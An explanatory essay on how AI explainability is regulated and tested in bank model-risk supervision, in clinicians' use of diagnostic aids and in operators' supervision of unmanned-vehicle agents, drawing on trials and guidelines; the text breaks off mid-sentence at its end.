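Under model-risk rules, banks should also rate their models by risk and examine the riskiest ones most closely. Complexity raises a model's risk rating, and the UK's guidelines list lack of explainability as one source of complexity. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues find it "somewhat ironic" that explainability therefore matters most for the models that lack it.

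The bank could run SHAP or a similar tool on the finished model, but Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list five weaknesses in such techniques:

- The explanation may not be faithful to the model.
- A small change in a borrower's data can produce a drastically different explanation.
- An explanation may not hold for a broader population than the one the validators studied.
- Nobody has a universally accepted metric for whether an explanation is correct or complete.
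- A misleading explanation can look plausible.

The last two are especially problematic for the capital model, because the bank saves money when the model's estimates are low. If several explanations are available and no test can show which is correct, the bank has a reason to prefer the one that makes a low estimate look sensible. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite Bordt and others, who concluded that these techniques don't work well when the people giving and receiving an explanation have conflicting interests.

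### Using a model that nobody can fully explain

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest that supervisors, as a first step, ask developers to justify choosing a complex model over a simpler one, though they don't conclude that banks should avoid complex models. Developers could compare the complex and simpler models in a range of scenarios with very different inputs. If a neural network predicts card defaults no better than a short set of rules, the bank has little reason to use the network.

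A bigger step would be to let a bank use a model that falls somewhat short of the explainability standard if it performs "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones. The supervisor would consider how risky the use is and require safeguards in return. These could include frequent tests of whether the results are stable and repeatable, closer monitoring, human oversight, and circuit breakers that automatically stop the model in extreme conditions.

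Capital models are harder because a ban would remove much of the bank's incentive to develop better ones, while full permission would let the bank use a model that nobody understands to calculate how much capital it needs. The FSI paper suggests two compromises. Supervisors could allow such models only for certain kinds of risk and exposure, or apply a stricter output floor.

An output floor limits how far a bank's own models can reduce its capital requirement. Suppose the regulator's standard method gives the bank €10 billion of risk-weighted assets, which are its assets adjusted for how risky they are, and its own model gives €6 billion. With a minimum capital requirement of 8%, the bank would need €800 million under the standard method and €480 million under its own. Basel III, the current international agreement on bank capital, sets the floor at 72.5% of the standard figure once it is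 fully in force. The bank must therefore use at least €7.25 billion, which requires €580 million. If supervisors set a floor of 85% for models they couldn't fully assess, it would need €680 million. (The 85% is invented, since the paper doesn't propose a number.)

The floor makes an error smaller even if nobody understands the model, but it doesn't reveal that there is an error. If the right figure were €9 billion, the bank would need €720 million and would be short of capital under either floor.

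### What the rules now let a supervisor check

Canada's banking and insurance supervisor, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), has since finished the guideline that the FSI paper reviewed as a draft. *Guideline E-23* (2025) takes effect on 1 May 2027. OSFI explained in a letter that it had added material on explainability throughout the guideline because firms asked for more guidance. The guideline tells each institution to set explainability requirements, which may vary with a model's purpose, its autonomy, the regulations that apply and its potential effect on customers. A reviewer independent of the developers then evaluates whether the model is explainable enough for its intended use.

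In the US, by contrast, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) mentions "interpretability measures" only as one possible way to assess conceptual soundness, alongside comparing the model with others. The Federal Reserve issued the guidance jointly with two other agencies in April 2026 to replace the 2011 version. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They won't criticise a bank merely for not following it, although they can still act against unsafe practices. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI.

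One of those agencies, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), also withdrew its handbook on model risk, according to its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026). The FSI paper had cited that handbook as an example of good practice because the handbook called for a decision on whether a hard-to-assess model was explainable enough for its use.

In November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a separate framework that mainly concerns generative and agentic AI, which it now calls "Super Intelligence". The framework suggests stronger controls where failure would have worse consequences, however sophisticated the technology is. A simple rules-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026),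 explainability is one of several factors a bank could consider when it classifies a use, and the framework sets no enforceable standards. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. Their umbrella group has published questions, documents and risk tiers for examiners, Pape (2026) reports in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*.

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to make high-risk systems "sufficiently transparent" for the organisations that deploy them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions on matters such as accuracy, known risks and human oversight. Under the Act as adopted, Article 13 applies to credit-scoring systems from 2 August 2026. The European Commission has proposed delaying this until December 2027 at the latest.

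The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) set out its expectations for AI agents in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026) on 24 November 2026. Albu (2026) writes in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that the FCA is mainly concerned about agents that go beyond giving information and begin to move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions. O'Hanlon (2026) reports in *FCA emphasises 'consumer transparency' in AI expectations* that firms must communicate transparently with customers. The FCA has also issued a joint statement on personal AI agents with the other members of the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which include the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator.

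| Rule | Which of the bank's systems it covers | What a supervisor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, Guideline E-23 | All three, though the bank may exempt a model with negligible risk | The bank's explainability requirements, the independent review, and the response to any weaknesses |
| US guidance of April 2026 | Credit and capital models | How the bank tested the model's design and results, and whether users know its limits |
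| OCC framework of November 2026 | Mainly the chatbot | What the system may do, who can stop it, and what happens if it fails |
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Credit model | Whether the instructions let the bank's staff interpret the score |
| FCA expectations on agents | The chatbot, if it becomes an agent that acts for customers | Whether the activity needs authorisation, and what the firm tells customers |

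If the bank let its chatbot refund fees or make transfers, the stakes would rise, even with the same underlying model. A link to the manual would no longer be enough, because the bank would need to know what the agent did and what information it used.

The table also shows that regulators don't agree on which system has the highest stakes. The capital model matters most to a prudential supervisor, whose job is to keep the bank solvent. But the AI Act treats credit scoring as high-risk, and not systems that calculate banks' capital requirements, because it focuses on harm to people. Canada's guideline defines model risk as financial harm to the institution, although banks may count the impact on customers when they rate a model. "Proportionate to the risk" can therefore justify different amounts of explanation for the same model, depending on whose risk the regulator considers.

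### No rule sets a pass mark

None of these rules defines in measurable terms how much explanation is enough, though they do include thresholds elsewhere. Under Canada's guideline, banks should define thresholds for breaches when they monitor a model, and the US guidance refers to a bank's "established performance thresholds". A bank can count defaults and compare them with the model's forecast, but it has no comparable way to measure explainability. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think a supervisor's verdict may often have to be "yes, to a certain extent", with the acceptable level depending on the context and on who is asking.

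Supervisors can check the procedure. An examiner in Canada will be able to see whether the bank set requirements, who reviewed the capital model, and whether the reviewer was independent. This is useful evidence of how carefully the bank works. But two banks could follow the guideline while setting different requirements for identical models, so compliance doesn't measure how explainable either model is.

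Article 13 comes closest to a testable standard because it describes what a reader should be able to do. A supervisor could give loan officers a set of scores with the provider's instructions and count how many they interpret correctly. The Act doesn't specify what proportion is enough.

A bank could also set its own threshold before validation begins. For instance, it might test simulatability by requiring validators who have studied the capital model's explanation to predict correctly whether its estimates will rise or fall in at least nine of ten economic scenarios. Nine would be arbitrary, but the supervisor could challenge it, and the developers couldn't lower the threshold after seeing the results.

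### Can safeguards replace an explanation?

All of the approaches above can allow models that are hard to explain. Canada's guideline lets a bank approve a model with known weaknesses if the bank either has compensating safeguards or can justify using the model anyway. The IAIS suggests guardrails and human oversight when an insurer can't reach the desired level of explainability, but it also advises considering simpler models where the risks are high.

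One objection is that banks have less reason to build models they understand if they can get approval by adding monitoring instead. The safeguards may also be weaker than they look, since a human overseer who doesn't understand the model may not recognise a bad output.

The objection to strict rules is that they would keep better models out of use. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues argue that a ban could stop banks and insurers from managing risks more effectively and serving customers better. UK Finance (2025), an industry group, similarly warns that premature regulation of agents could slow down useful products. But this objection holds only if the complex model really is better. The FSI paper itself cites work by OSFI and the Global Risk Institute cautioning that complex models don't always predict more accurately than interpretable ones.

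For the credit model, the bank can test that assumption. Thousands of borrowers repay or default each year, so it can compare the complex model with a simple one and show the supervisor the difference. For the capital model, the bank most needs to know how borrowers will behave in a severe recession, and it may have data from only one or two. A waiver that depends on clearly superior performance is therefore hardest to justify for the capital model, where the stakes are highest. That is a good reason to limit the damage with an output floor instead of relying on evidence that the model performs well.

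Whether a safeguard can replace an explanation depends on what the explanation was for. If the supervisor wanted protection against losses, extra capital provides some of it. If validators wanted to find errors, they can find some by testing the model's outputs, but probably not those that appear only in unfamiliar conditions. But the law entitles a refused applicant to the reasons for her refusal, and neither capital nor monitoring can provide them.

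### When the vendor has the evidence

So far the bank has been able to inspect its own models, but many banks buy theirs. In a 2024 survey of UK financial firms by the Bank of England and the FCA, half of the respondents only partly understood the AI they used, because it came from third parties.

Regulators generally hold the bank responsible anyway. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports that a firm and its senior managers keep their regulatory obligations when they use agents. According to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026), technology companies may also come under regulation if their products start arranging loans or making payments for consumers. But holding the bank responsible doesn't give it access to the vendor's code or training data.

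The guidelines in the FSI review differ on this. Japan's accept validation based on the best information available. The UAE's central bank is stricter and forbids banks to treat a third-party model as fit for purpose unless they fully understand it. Applied literally, that rule would probably exclude most commercial language models, since developers seldom disclose how they trained them. The new US guidance notes that vendors might not share their code, data and methods, but still describes understanding a vendor model's design and development data as sound practice for a bank.

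Suppose the bank's chatbot runs on a vendor's language model, and a clerk follows its advice and closes the wrong account. A month later, an examiner asks what happened. The vendor has since updated the model, so the bank can't rerun the question on the version that gave the advice. Even the old version might give a different answer, because language models usually choose each word partly at random. Model-risk rules often require a new review when a model changes, but Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that it isn't clear what counts as a change for an AI model.

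The bank can prepare for this by recording the clerk's question, the pages of the manual the system retrieved, the model version and the answer. The examiner could then see whether the chatbot had retrieved the wrong page or misread the right one. To learn why it misread the page, the bank would probably need the vendor's help, which it would have to negotiate in the contract. In the EU, a code of practice for developers of general-purpose models includes a form listing the information they need to share, which Pérez-Cruz and colleagues think partly solves the problem.

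## A doctor with a diagnostic aid: do explanations improve decisions?

A hospital doctor who gets a suggested diagnosis from an AI system may have only a few minutes to accept or reject it, while a bank examiner can take weeks to review a model. The doctor needs to judge whether the suggestion is good, but she doesn't need to understand the whole system. So the natural way to measure an explanation is to check whether doctors diagnose more patients correctly with it than without it.

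### Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice

Over-reliance is the share of wrong advice that a doctor accepts, and under-reliance is the share of right advice that she rejects. An explanation that only makes the system more persuasive will lower under-reliance and raise over-reliance, and her decisions can end up worse than they would be with no explanation.

In an invented example, an AI system examines X-rays from 100 patients and classifies each patient as having pneumonia or not. It is correct for 80 patients and wrong for 20. There are only two possible answers, so a doctor who rejects wrong advice reaches the right diagnosis.

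| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted (of 80) | 72 | 76 |
| Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | 6 | 14 |
| Under-reliance | 10% | 5% |
| Over-reliance | 30% | 70% |
| Correct diagnoses | 72 + 14 = 86 | 76 + 6 = 82 |

With the explanation, the doctor accepts the advice 90 times instead of 78, and four more patients get the wrong diagnosis. A survey would probably show that she trusts the system more, and the vendor might advertise this.

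If p is the share of cases in which the system is right, then:

change in accuracy = p × (fall in under-reliance) − (1 − p) × (rise in over-reliance)

Here that is 0.8 × 0.05 − 0.2 × 0.40 = −0.04, a drop of four percentage points. If the system were right 95% of the time and the doctor's habits changed by the same amounts, the explanation would raise accuracy by almost three points. It would break even if the system were right about 89% of the time. The same explanation can therefore raise accuracy with one model and lower it with another, even if doctors respond to it in the same way.

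These simple rates count a doctor as accepting advice even when she had already reached the same diagnosis herself. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, use two narrower measures that Schemmer and others devised. The doctor answers first, then sees the advice and can change her answer. "Relative AI reliance" is the share of cases in which she switched to the system's answer when her first answer was wrong and the system was right. "Relative self-reliance" is the share in which she kept her first answer when it was right and the system was wrong. Ideally both would be 100%.

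Doctors sometimes trust AI too little. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, an online experiment, dermatologists kept their own correct answers 86% of the time but switched to correct advice only 10% of the time. A more persuasive explanation might have helped them.

### The Jabbour trial

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a bad model. The trial included 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. It ran between April 2022 and January 2023, before language models were common as diagnostic aids.

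Each clinician read descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged how likely each of three conditions was to be a cause: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The first two cases had no AI predictions and served as a baseline. The next six included predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. In the last case, according to The Hospitalist, the clinicians got advice from a hypothetical colleague instead.

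The researchers randomly assigned 226 of the clinicians to see explanations with the predictions, and the other 231 saw the predictions alone. The explanations were heat maps, which highlight the parts of an X-ray that influenced the model most.

| What the clinicians saw | Accuracy | Change from baseline, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | |
| Standard model, prediction only | 75.9% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
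| Standard model with heat map | 77.4% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model, prediction only | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with heat map | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The biased model hurt decisions far more than the standard model helped them. Heat maps recovered only about two points of the loss, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the trial can't rule out that heat maps undo more than half of the harm, or that they make it slightly worse.

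The heat maps did reveal what was wrong. *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, by Malcom and Smith, describes one biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, which is common at that age. A clinician who noticed this could have worked out that the model was responding to the patient's age rather than her lungs. But reaching that conclusion from a coloured patch on an X-ray takes several steps of reasoning, which apparently few clinicians completed. An explanation can be faithful and still not improve a decision, because the reader has to notice what it shows, see why that is a problem, and then decide to overrule the model.

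### When the explanation is in plain English

Language models can produce written explanations, which should be easier to check than a heat map. Several trials from 2025 and 2026 have tested this, with mixed results.

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, gave 257 medical students in China 15 prescribing questions each. The students chose between five drugs, then saw a recommendation from GPT-4o, which was right about 73% of the time. Some also saw its reasoning. Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when the advice was wrong. Showing the model's uncertainty as a percentage didn't help. Explanations of wrong advice lowered accuracy by 6.6 points when the percentage was shown and by 3.1 points when it wasn't.

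Khanna and colleagues call this a paradox and argue against requiring explanations everywhere. But explanations raised their students' accuracy by 3.3 points on average (0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9). If the two effects stayed the same, explanations would raise average accuracy for any model that was right more than about 44% of the time. The argument for withholding them therefore has to be based on who is harmed and how badly. For instance, the most competent and appropriately cautious students lost 12.4 points when the advice was wrong.

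*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller trial with 111 medical students. Misleading explanations lowered the students' accuracy, and correct ones did not significantly improve it.

Experienced doctors may be harder to mislead. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared 623 members of the public with 153 primary care physicians. The public judged whether photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. Each person saw 12 photographs, and the AI was right about 10. Some people saw only its prediction and confidence, while others also saw a heat map, similar images or a written explanation.

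When the AI was right, the written explanation raised the public's accuracy by 13.4 points, compared with 8.6 for the prediction alone. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy fell by 21.1 points with the explanation and 14.6 without it. The physicians had the harder task of naming the skin condition in a photograph. Wrong predictions hardly changed their accuracy, whichever explanation they saw. They gained most from the prediction alone and least from the written explanation, but the difference wasn't significant.

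In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe quotes Xu's view that clinicians check the AI against a diagnosis they already have in mind. Xu may be right, but the trial is weak evidence for this view. Without AI, the physicians' first answer was right only 11.5% of the time, so they had few correct answers that bad advice could change. The 320 medical students who did the same task provide better evidence, because a larger share of them than of the physicians got cases right only when the AI did.

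The result most favourable to explanations comes from radiology. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 US radiologists 20 real cases each. One group worked without AI. The others got GPT-4's advice as a short standard answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those with the short answer.

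Spitzer and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that the reasoning helped radiologists catch GPT-4's mistakes. Radiologists accepted 30% of wrong diagnoses that came with step-by-step reasoning, and a similar share, 25% to 31%, of those in the short answers. Some of the improvement came from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it didn't. The step-by-step format still had an advantage in one analysis that adjusted for this, but there was no significant advantage in another that kept only the cases where all the formats were equally right or wrong.

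### Citations as explanations

A doctor could also check the advice against its sources. Chanda and colleagues built CORA, an agent that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports until it judges that it has found enough, then answers with citations. The researchers gave 46 dermatology physicians 16 questions each. For each question, the physicians answered, looked at CORA's answer, rated whether its sources supported it, and answered again.

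Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the physicians were wrong and CORA was right, they switched to its answer 64% of the time. When they were right and it was wrong, they kept their own answer 65% of the time. But both rates depended heavily on whether they thought at least one citation supported the advice:

| | No citation seemed supportive | At least one did |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to CORA's correct answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
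| Kept their own correct answer when CORA was wrong | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

Paying attention to citations was sensible, because CORA was right more often when its sources supported it. But when a wrong answer had a convincing source, most of the physicians who could have caught the error missed it. These figures don't prove that the citations caused this, since every physician saw citations and nobody randomly assigned which ones looked supportive. A physician who already found CORA's answer persuasive may have judged its sources more generously. The bottom row also covers only 48 decisions.

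Older trials are also inconclusive. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review, found 13 studies of whether explanations improved clinicians' performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found harm. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports improvements in 23 of 34 studies. However, many of those studies compared doctors before and after they received help, so the improvements may have come from the AI's advice rather than its explanations.

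*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* compares AI advice with and without explanations. With explanations, the average accuracy of its 76 dermatologists rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, although 20 of them got worse. Most of these trials fit the summary of clinical research in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), which says that almost every kind of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give to advice, without necessarily helping them tell right advice from wrong.

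### How an unfaithful explanation can pass

In Xu and colleagues' experiment, an image classifier made each prediction, and a separate model, GPT-4V, then wrote the explanation. If GPT-4V mentioned an irregular border, that was a reason a dermatologist might give, but nobody had shown that the classifier used it.

Even so, the public's accuracy rose by 7.7 points with these explanations and by 4.8 with the prediction alone. The difference between the displays wasn't significant overall, but its direction is easy to explain. The AI was right in 10 of the 12 cases, so anything that made people follow it more often would tend to raise their scores, even if it gave them no information about the diagnosis.

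A hospital could reasonably choose a display because it leads to better diagnoses. But it would need to run faithfulness tests, like those researchers apply to credit models, before using the explanations to find out why the classifier fails on certain patients.

### Does medicine need explanations at all?

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that doctors should care more about whether an AI system has proved accurate than about whether anyone can explain it. Medicine already uses drugs that work for reasons nobody fully understands. Marzyeh Ghassemi, who later worked on the Xu study, argued with two colleagues in 2021 that current explanation methods can't reliably tell a doctor whether to trust a particular output, and that thorough validation was a better safeguard. Some participants in the focus groups for *Artificial Intelligence in Eating Disorder Treatment* also said that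 clinicians can't always fully explain their own decisions.

*Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* replies with the case of a model that predicts which pneumonia patients are likely to die. The model had learned that asthma lowers the risk, which was true in the training data because hospitals had treated patients with asthma especially aggressively in intensive care. A doctor who used the model to decide whom to send home would discharge some of the patients in most danger.

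This is a strong reply because ordinary validation could easily miss the problem. Records from the same hospitals would contain the same pattern, so the model would look accurate. A trial that let the model influence admissions would expose the flaw, but possibly only after patients had been harmed. An explanation that listed asthma as a reason for low risk would alarm any doctor immediately. She can question it much more easily than a highlighted bone, because it contains a claim she can compare with what she knows.

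But someone only has to find that flaw once, preferably before the model is used on patients. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* recommends global explanations for this, for example to check whether a model gives too much weight to race or age. London and Ghassemi could accept this and still doubt that a doctor needs an explanation with every prediction.

*Designing AI tools to advance health equity* defends explanations for individual patients. A doctor in a well-funded hospital can check the AI's advice with another test or ask a specialist. A doctor in a poorer country may have neither option, which makes the explanation more important. This need is real, but the paper's evidence is mainly that clinicians like explained advice better and accept it more readily. Readier acceptance could be dangerous if the doctor has no other way to catch an error.

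The trials so far support validation more than explanation as protection against wrong advice. But validating a model on its own doesn't show how well doctors will perform with it. In the radiology trial, GPT-4 alone was more accurate than every group of radiologists, including those who had its advice. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) cites a meta-analysis that similarly found that people working with AI did no better on average than the better of the two alone. A hospital therefore has to test how doctors perform with the model as well as the model itself.

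### What developers should tell users

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency published joint principles on transparency in June 2024. The FDA's *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* sets out what developers should tell the people who use a device or make decisions about it:

- what the device is for, who should use it and on which patients
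- what goes in, what comes out, and whether the output should inform a clinician's judgement or replace it
- how well it performs, with its benefits and risks
- how the developer trained and tested it, including summaries of clinical studies
- its known biases, ways of failing and gaps in the data, such as groups of patients with too few examples
- how the developer monitors it, and when it changes

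Developers should also describe the model's "logic", meaning how it reaches an output, but only when this information is "available and easily understood". These principles are guidance and allow a device that nobody can explain, although Khanna and colleagues portray regulators as converging on mandatory explanations.

The item about known biases would probably be the most useful one on the list for the biased pneumonia model. A doctor who reads the label "overestimates pneumonia in patients over 80" knows when to be careful without having to interpret a heat map. Jabbour and colleagues didn't test such a label, and a developer can write one only after finding the bias.

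### Why these trials are hard to run

Researchers need to know the right answer to count wrong advice. In a hospital, the true diagnosis may emerge only weeks later or not at all, and the doctor's decision affects which tests the patient gets. Written cases with settled answers avoid these problems, but the doctor doesn't see a patient. Xu's physicians, for example, had to diagnose from a photograph, without a medical history or an examination. Such studies can also miss the time pressure of a busy ward, which *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, links to over-reliance in some studies.

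The participants matter too, since medical students and physicians seemed to respond differently in Xu's experiment.

Accurate systems are especially hard to test because they make few mistakes. Suppose researchers want to know whether an explanation reduces over-reliance from 40% to 30%. With the usual 80% power and 5% significance level, they need about 350 pieces of wrong advice in each group. That requires 3,500 cases per group if the system is wrong 10% of the time, and more than 17,000 if it is wrong 2% of the time. The real numbers would be higher, because one doctor's decisions tend to resemble each other. Researchers can plant extra errors, as Jabbour and colleagues did, but then doctors see far more bad advice than they would at work, and may become suspicious.

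The model may also be out of date by the time a trial is finished. The language models in these experiments include GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout, and newer models have since overtaken all three. Persuasive explanations would help more on average if the model were more accurate, but its remaining errors might be harder to spot.

The way a diagnostic aid presents its answer can change a trial's result, even when the model and the cases stay the same. When GPT-4 gave radiologists a list of five diagnoses and the first one was wrong, they chose it 63% to 80% of the time, more than twice as often as they accepted a wrong short answer. A hospital that switched from one format to the other would need a new trial.

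## An operator supervising unmanned vehicles: does the person understand the agent?

An operator who supervises unmanned vehicles works with an agent that keeps acting, whereas a doctor using a diagnostic aid judges a single suggestion. The agent picks vehicles, plans their routes and changes the plan when the weather turns or fuel runs low, and the operator may have to step in at any point. The question is therefore both whether she made the right decision about one plan and whether she understands the agent well enough to know when to intervene.

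Researchers have been trying to measure this for more than a decade, mostly for the military and mostly with students at simulated control stations.

### What the operator's screen shows

Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014) proposed the SAT model, which guides many of these experiments, in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*. They use "transparency" to mean how well a display helps an operator understand an agent's intent, performance, plans and reasoning, which is closer to explainability than to mere access to information. Their model borrows from engineer Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which a person first perceives what is around her, then understands what it means, then predicts what will happen next.

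Suppose an operator guards a harbour with several drones. A small boat has stopped near a fuel depot after dark, and the agent recommends sending Drone 2 to look at it, although Drone 1 is closer.

Level 1 of the SAT model covers what the agent is doing and what it intends. The screen shows the current goal, each drone's position, speed and fuel, and the agent's proposed route as a dashed line. In one prototype that Chen and colleagues describe, the line becomes solid once the operator confirms the plan.

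Level 2 covers the reasons. Drone 1's icon is large because the drone could arrive soon, but faint because it has no night camera and so is badly equipped for the job. A row of blocks shows how much fuel the plan would use, and any blocks below the refuelling line turn red.

Level 3 covers what the agent predicts and how uncertain the prediction is. Drone 2 should arrive in six minutes, but a wide band around its projected path shows that wind could push it off course. The weather report used for the estimate appears in yellow because it is two hours old.

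Uncertainty is the hardest of these to display well. A rise in the chance of success from 0.95 to 0.99 looks small, but it looks like a fivefold increase when written as odds, from 19:1 to 99:1. Chen and colleagues suggest showing ranges or graphics instead of bare probabilities, though they admit that the research is far from clear.

In Endsley's theory each level builds on the one below, but the SAT levels are separate kinds of information, and a designer can leave one out. Chen and colleagues think an operator in a hurry might need only the proposed action and its likely result.

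They also don't expect trust to rise whenever a display shows more information. If the operator learns that the agent is relying on an old weather report, she should trust its plan less.

### Stopping the task to ask questions

The most direct test of understanding is to freeze the simulation and question the operator about the agent. Researchers call this the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique. The questions can follow the three levels: where the robot is going, why it chose that route, and what it predicts will happen to its fuel.

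Selkowitz and others used this method with a simulated robot that carried supplies for a squad of soldiers. Participants watched for threats while keeping track of the robot, and the simulation paused when the robot met an obstacle. Each person used four displays. One showed only basic information, and the other three successively added reasons, predictions and uncertainty.

*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) reports that participants knew equally well what the robot was doing whichever display they had. Adding predictions to a display that already gave the robot's reasons helped participants understand those reasons better and say more accurately what would happen next. Adding information about uncertainty brought no measurable further improvement. The effects were modest, accounting for about 6% of the variation in scores.

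Part of the improvement is unsurprising because two of the four displays had just shown the answer when the researchers asked what the robot predicted. A good score on that question shows that people read and remembered the display, but not that they could tell when the prediction was wrong.

### Scoring decisions, time and effort

Experimenters can also count how often operators accept the agent's correct plans and reject its wrong ones. The two possible errors, rejecting a correct plan and accepting a wrong one, are the same as in the medical trials. An operator may also correctly reject a plan but then choose another bad one. Chen and colleagues list this as a separate outcome, but it can't occur in the many experiments that offer only two plans, one of which is correct.

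Response time is easy to record but hard to interpret, because a quick answer may mean that the display made the situation clear or that the operator didn't check.

For workload, many studies use a questionnaire developed at NASA, the Task Load Index. The operator rates six sources of load from 0 to 100: mental, physical and time demands, effort, frustration, and how well she thinks she performed. She then goes through all 15 possible pairs and picks the source in each pair that contributed more. The number of times she picks a source is its weight:

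workload = (sum of each rating × its weight) ÷ 15

If she rates mental demand 80 (weight 5), time demand 70 (4), effort 60 (3), frustration 40 (2), performance 30 (1) and physical demand 10 (0), her workload is 970 ÷ 15, or about 65. In some experiments, operators instead give a single rating from 1 to 10 after every mission, which records changes they might forget by the end.

### The Mercado experiment

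*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) reports what is probably the most encouraging test of the SAT model. College students directed a mixed group of unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended Plan A and offered Plan B as its second choice, and the student picked one.

Every student completed eight missions with each of three displays. The first display gave only the plan. The second added the agent's reasons, in a text box and in a chart whose wedges stood for factors such as speed and coverage. The third added uncertainty, shown by see-through wedges and vehicle icons and by statements such as "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed."

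The agent's first choice was wrong in three of every eight missions. The first two columns below are based on rates in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for the Australian defence department. The last column combines them, using five correct plans for every three wrong ones.

| Display | Correct plans accepted | Wrong plans rejected | Right decisions overall |
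|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% |

A student who accepted every plan would have been right 62.5% of the time. Seeing the agent's reasons helped students accept correct plans and reject wrong ones. Seeing its uncertainty helped them reject wrong plans but made no significant difference to how often they accepted correct ones. Response times and workload did not increase.

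The source of the agent's mistakes probably explains much of this success. The agent was wrong when it didn't account for outside information, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report, which the students received in messages. Once they could see which factors the agent had weighed, they could notice what it had left out. In the harbour, the operator might have just read that helicopters are crossing Drone 2's route. If the agent's list of reasons doesn't mention helicopters, she can suspect that it didn't account for them. The list would help her much less if the agent had misjudged something that she couldn't judge either.

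The agent was also wrong unusually often. If it had been right 90% of the time and the students had accepted right and wrong plans at the same rates as before, their decisions with the fullest display would have been right 88% of the time, slightly below the 90% they would have achieved by accepting every plan. They would probably have accepted more plans from a better agent, so the actual figure could differ, but as with the diagnostic aids, the benefit depends on how often the agent is right. Each student saw only three wrong plans per display, so the rejection rates are weak evidence about any one student.

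Stowers and others repeated the experiment but changed the interface to separate predictions from uncertainty. Students again performed best with the fullest display and reported no extra workload, but this time they took longer to respond.

### When more information doesn't catch more errors

In 2017, Bhaskara found only five relevant studies. Showing people the agent's reasons generally improved their performance, but adding further information did so less reliably. In one study, participants planned routes for a squad of soldiers with a robot. They used less fuel when the display gave reasons than when it gave only basic information, but fuel use rose again when the display also showed how each route would affect the squad's resources.

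*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) summarises later reviews, which found that greater transparency can be associated with more accurate decisions without extra time or effort. But the 2024 experiment shows that overall accuracy can hide a failure to reject wrong advice.

In that experiment, 131 students chose between two vehicles for each of 200 missions. They had to compare the vehicles' travel time, fuel use and how easy each was to spot, and adjust for conditions such as rain on the route. Software recommended one vehicle and was wrong a quarter of the time. The more detailed display had bar charts showing how the software had calculated each score. If the software had failed to account for the rain, the rain symbol was missing from the chart, so a careful student could see the mistake.

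With this display, students accepted more of the correct recommendations, decided faster, felt less workload and trusted the software more. But they didn't reject more of the wrong recommendations.

Researchers often summarise such results with two numbers from signal detection theory. H is the share of correct recommendations that people accept, F is the share of wrong ones that they accept, and z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve:

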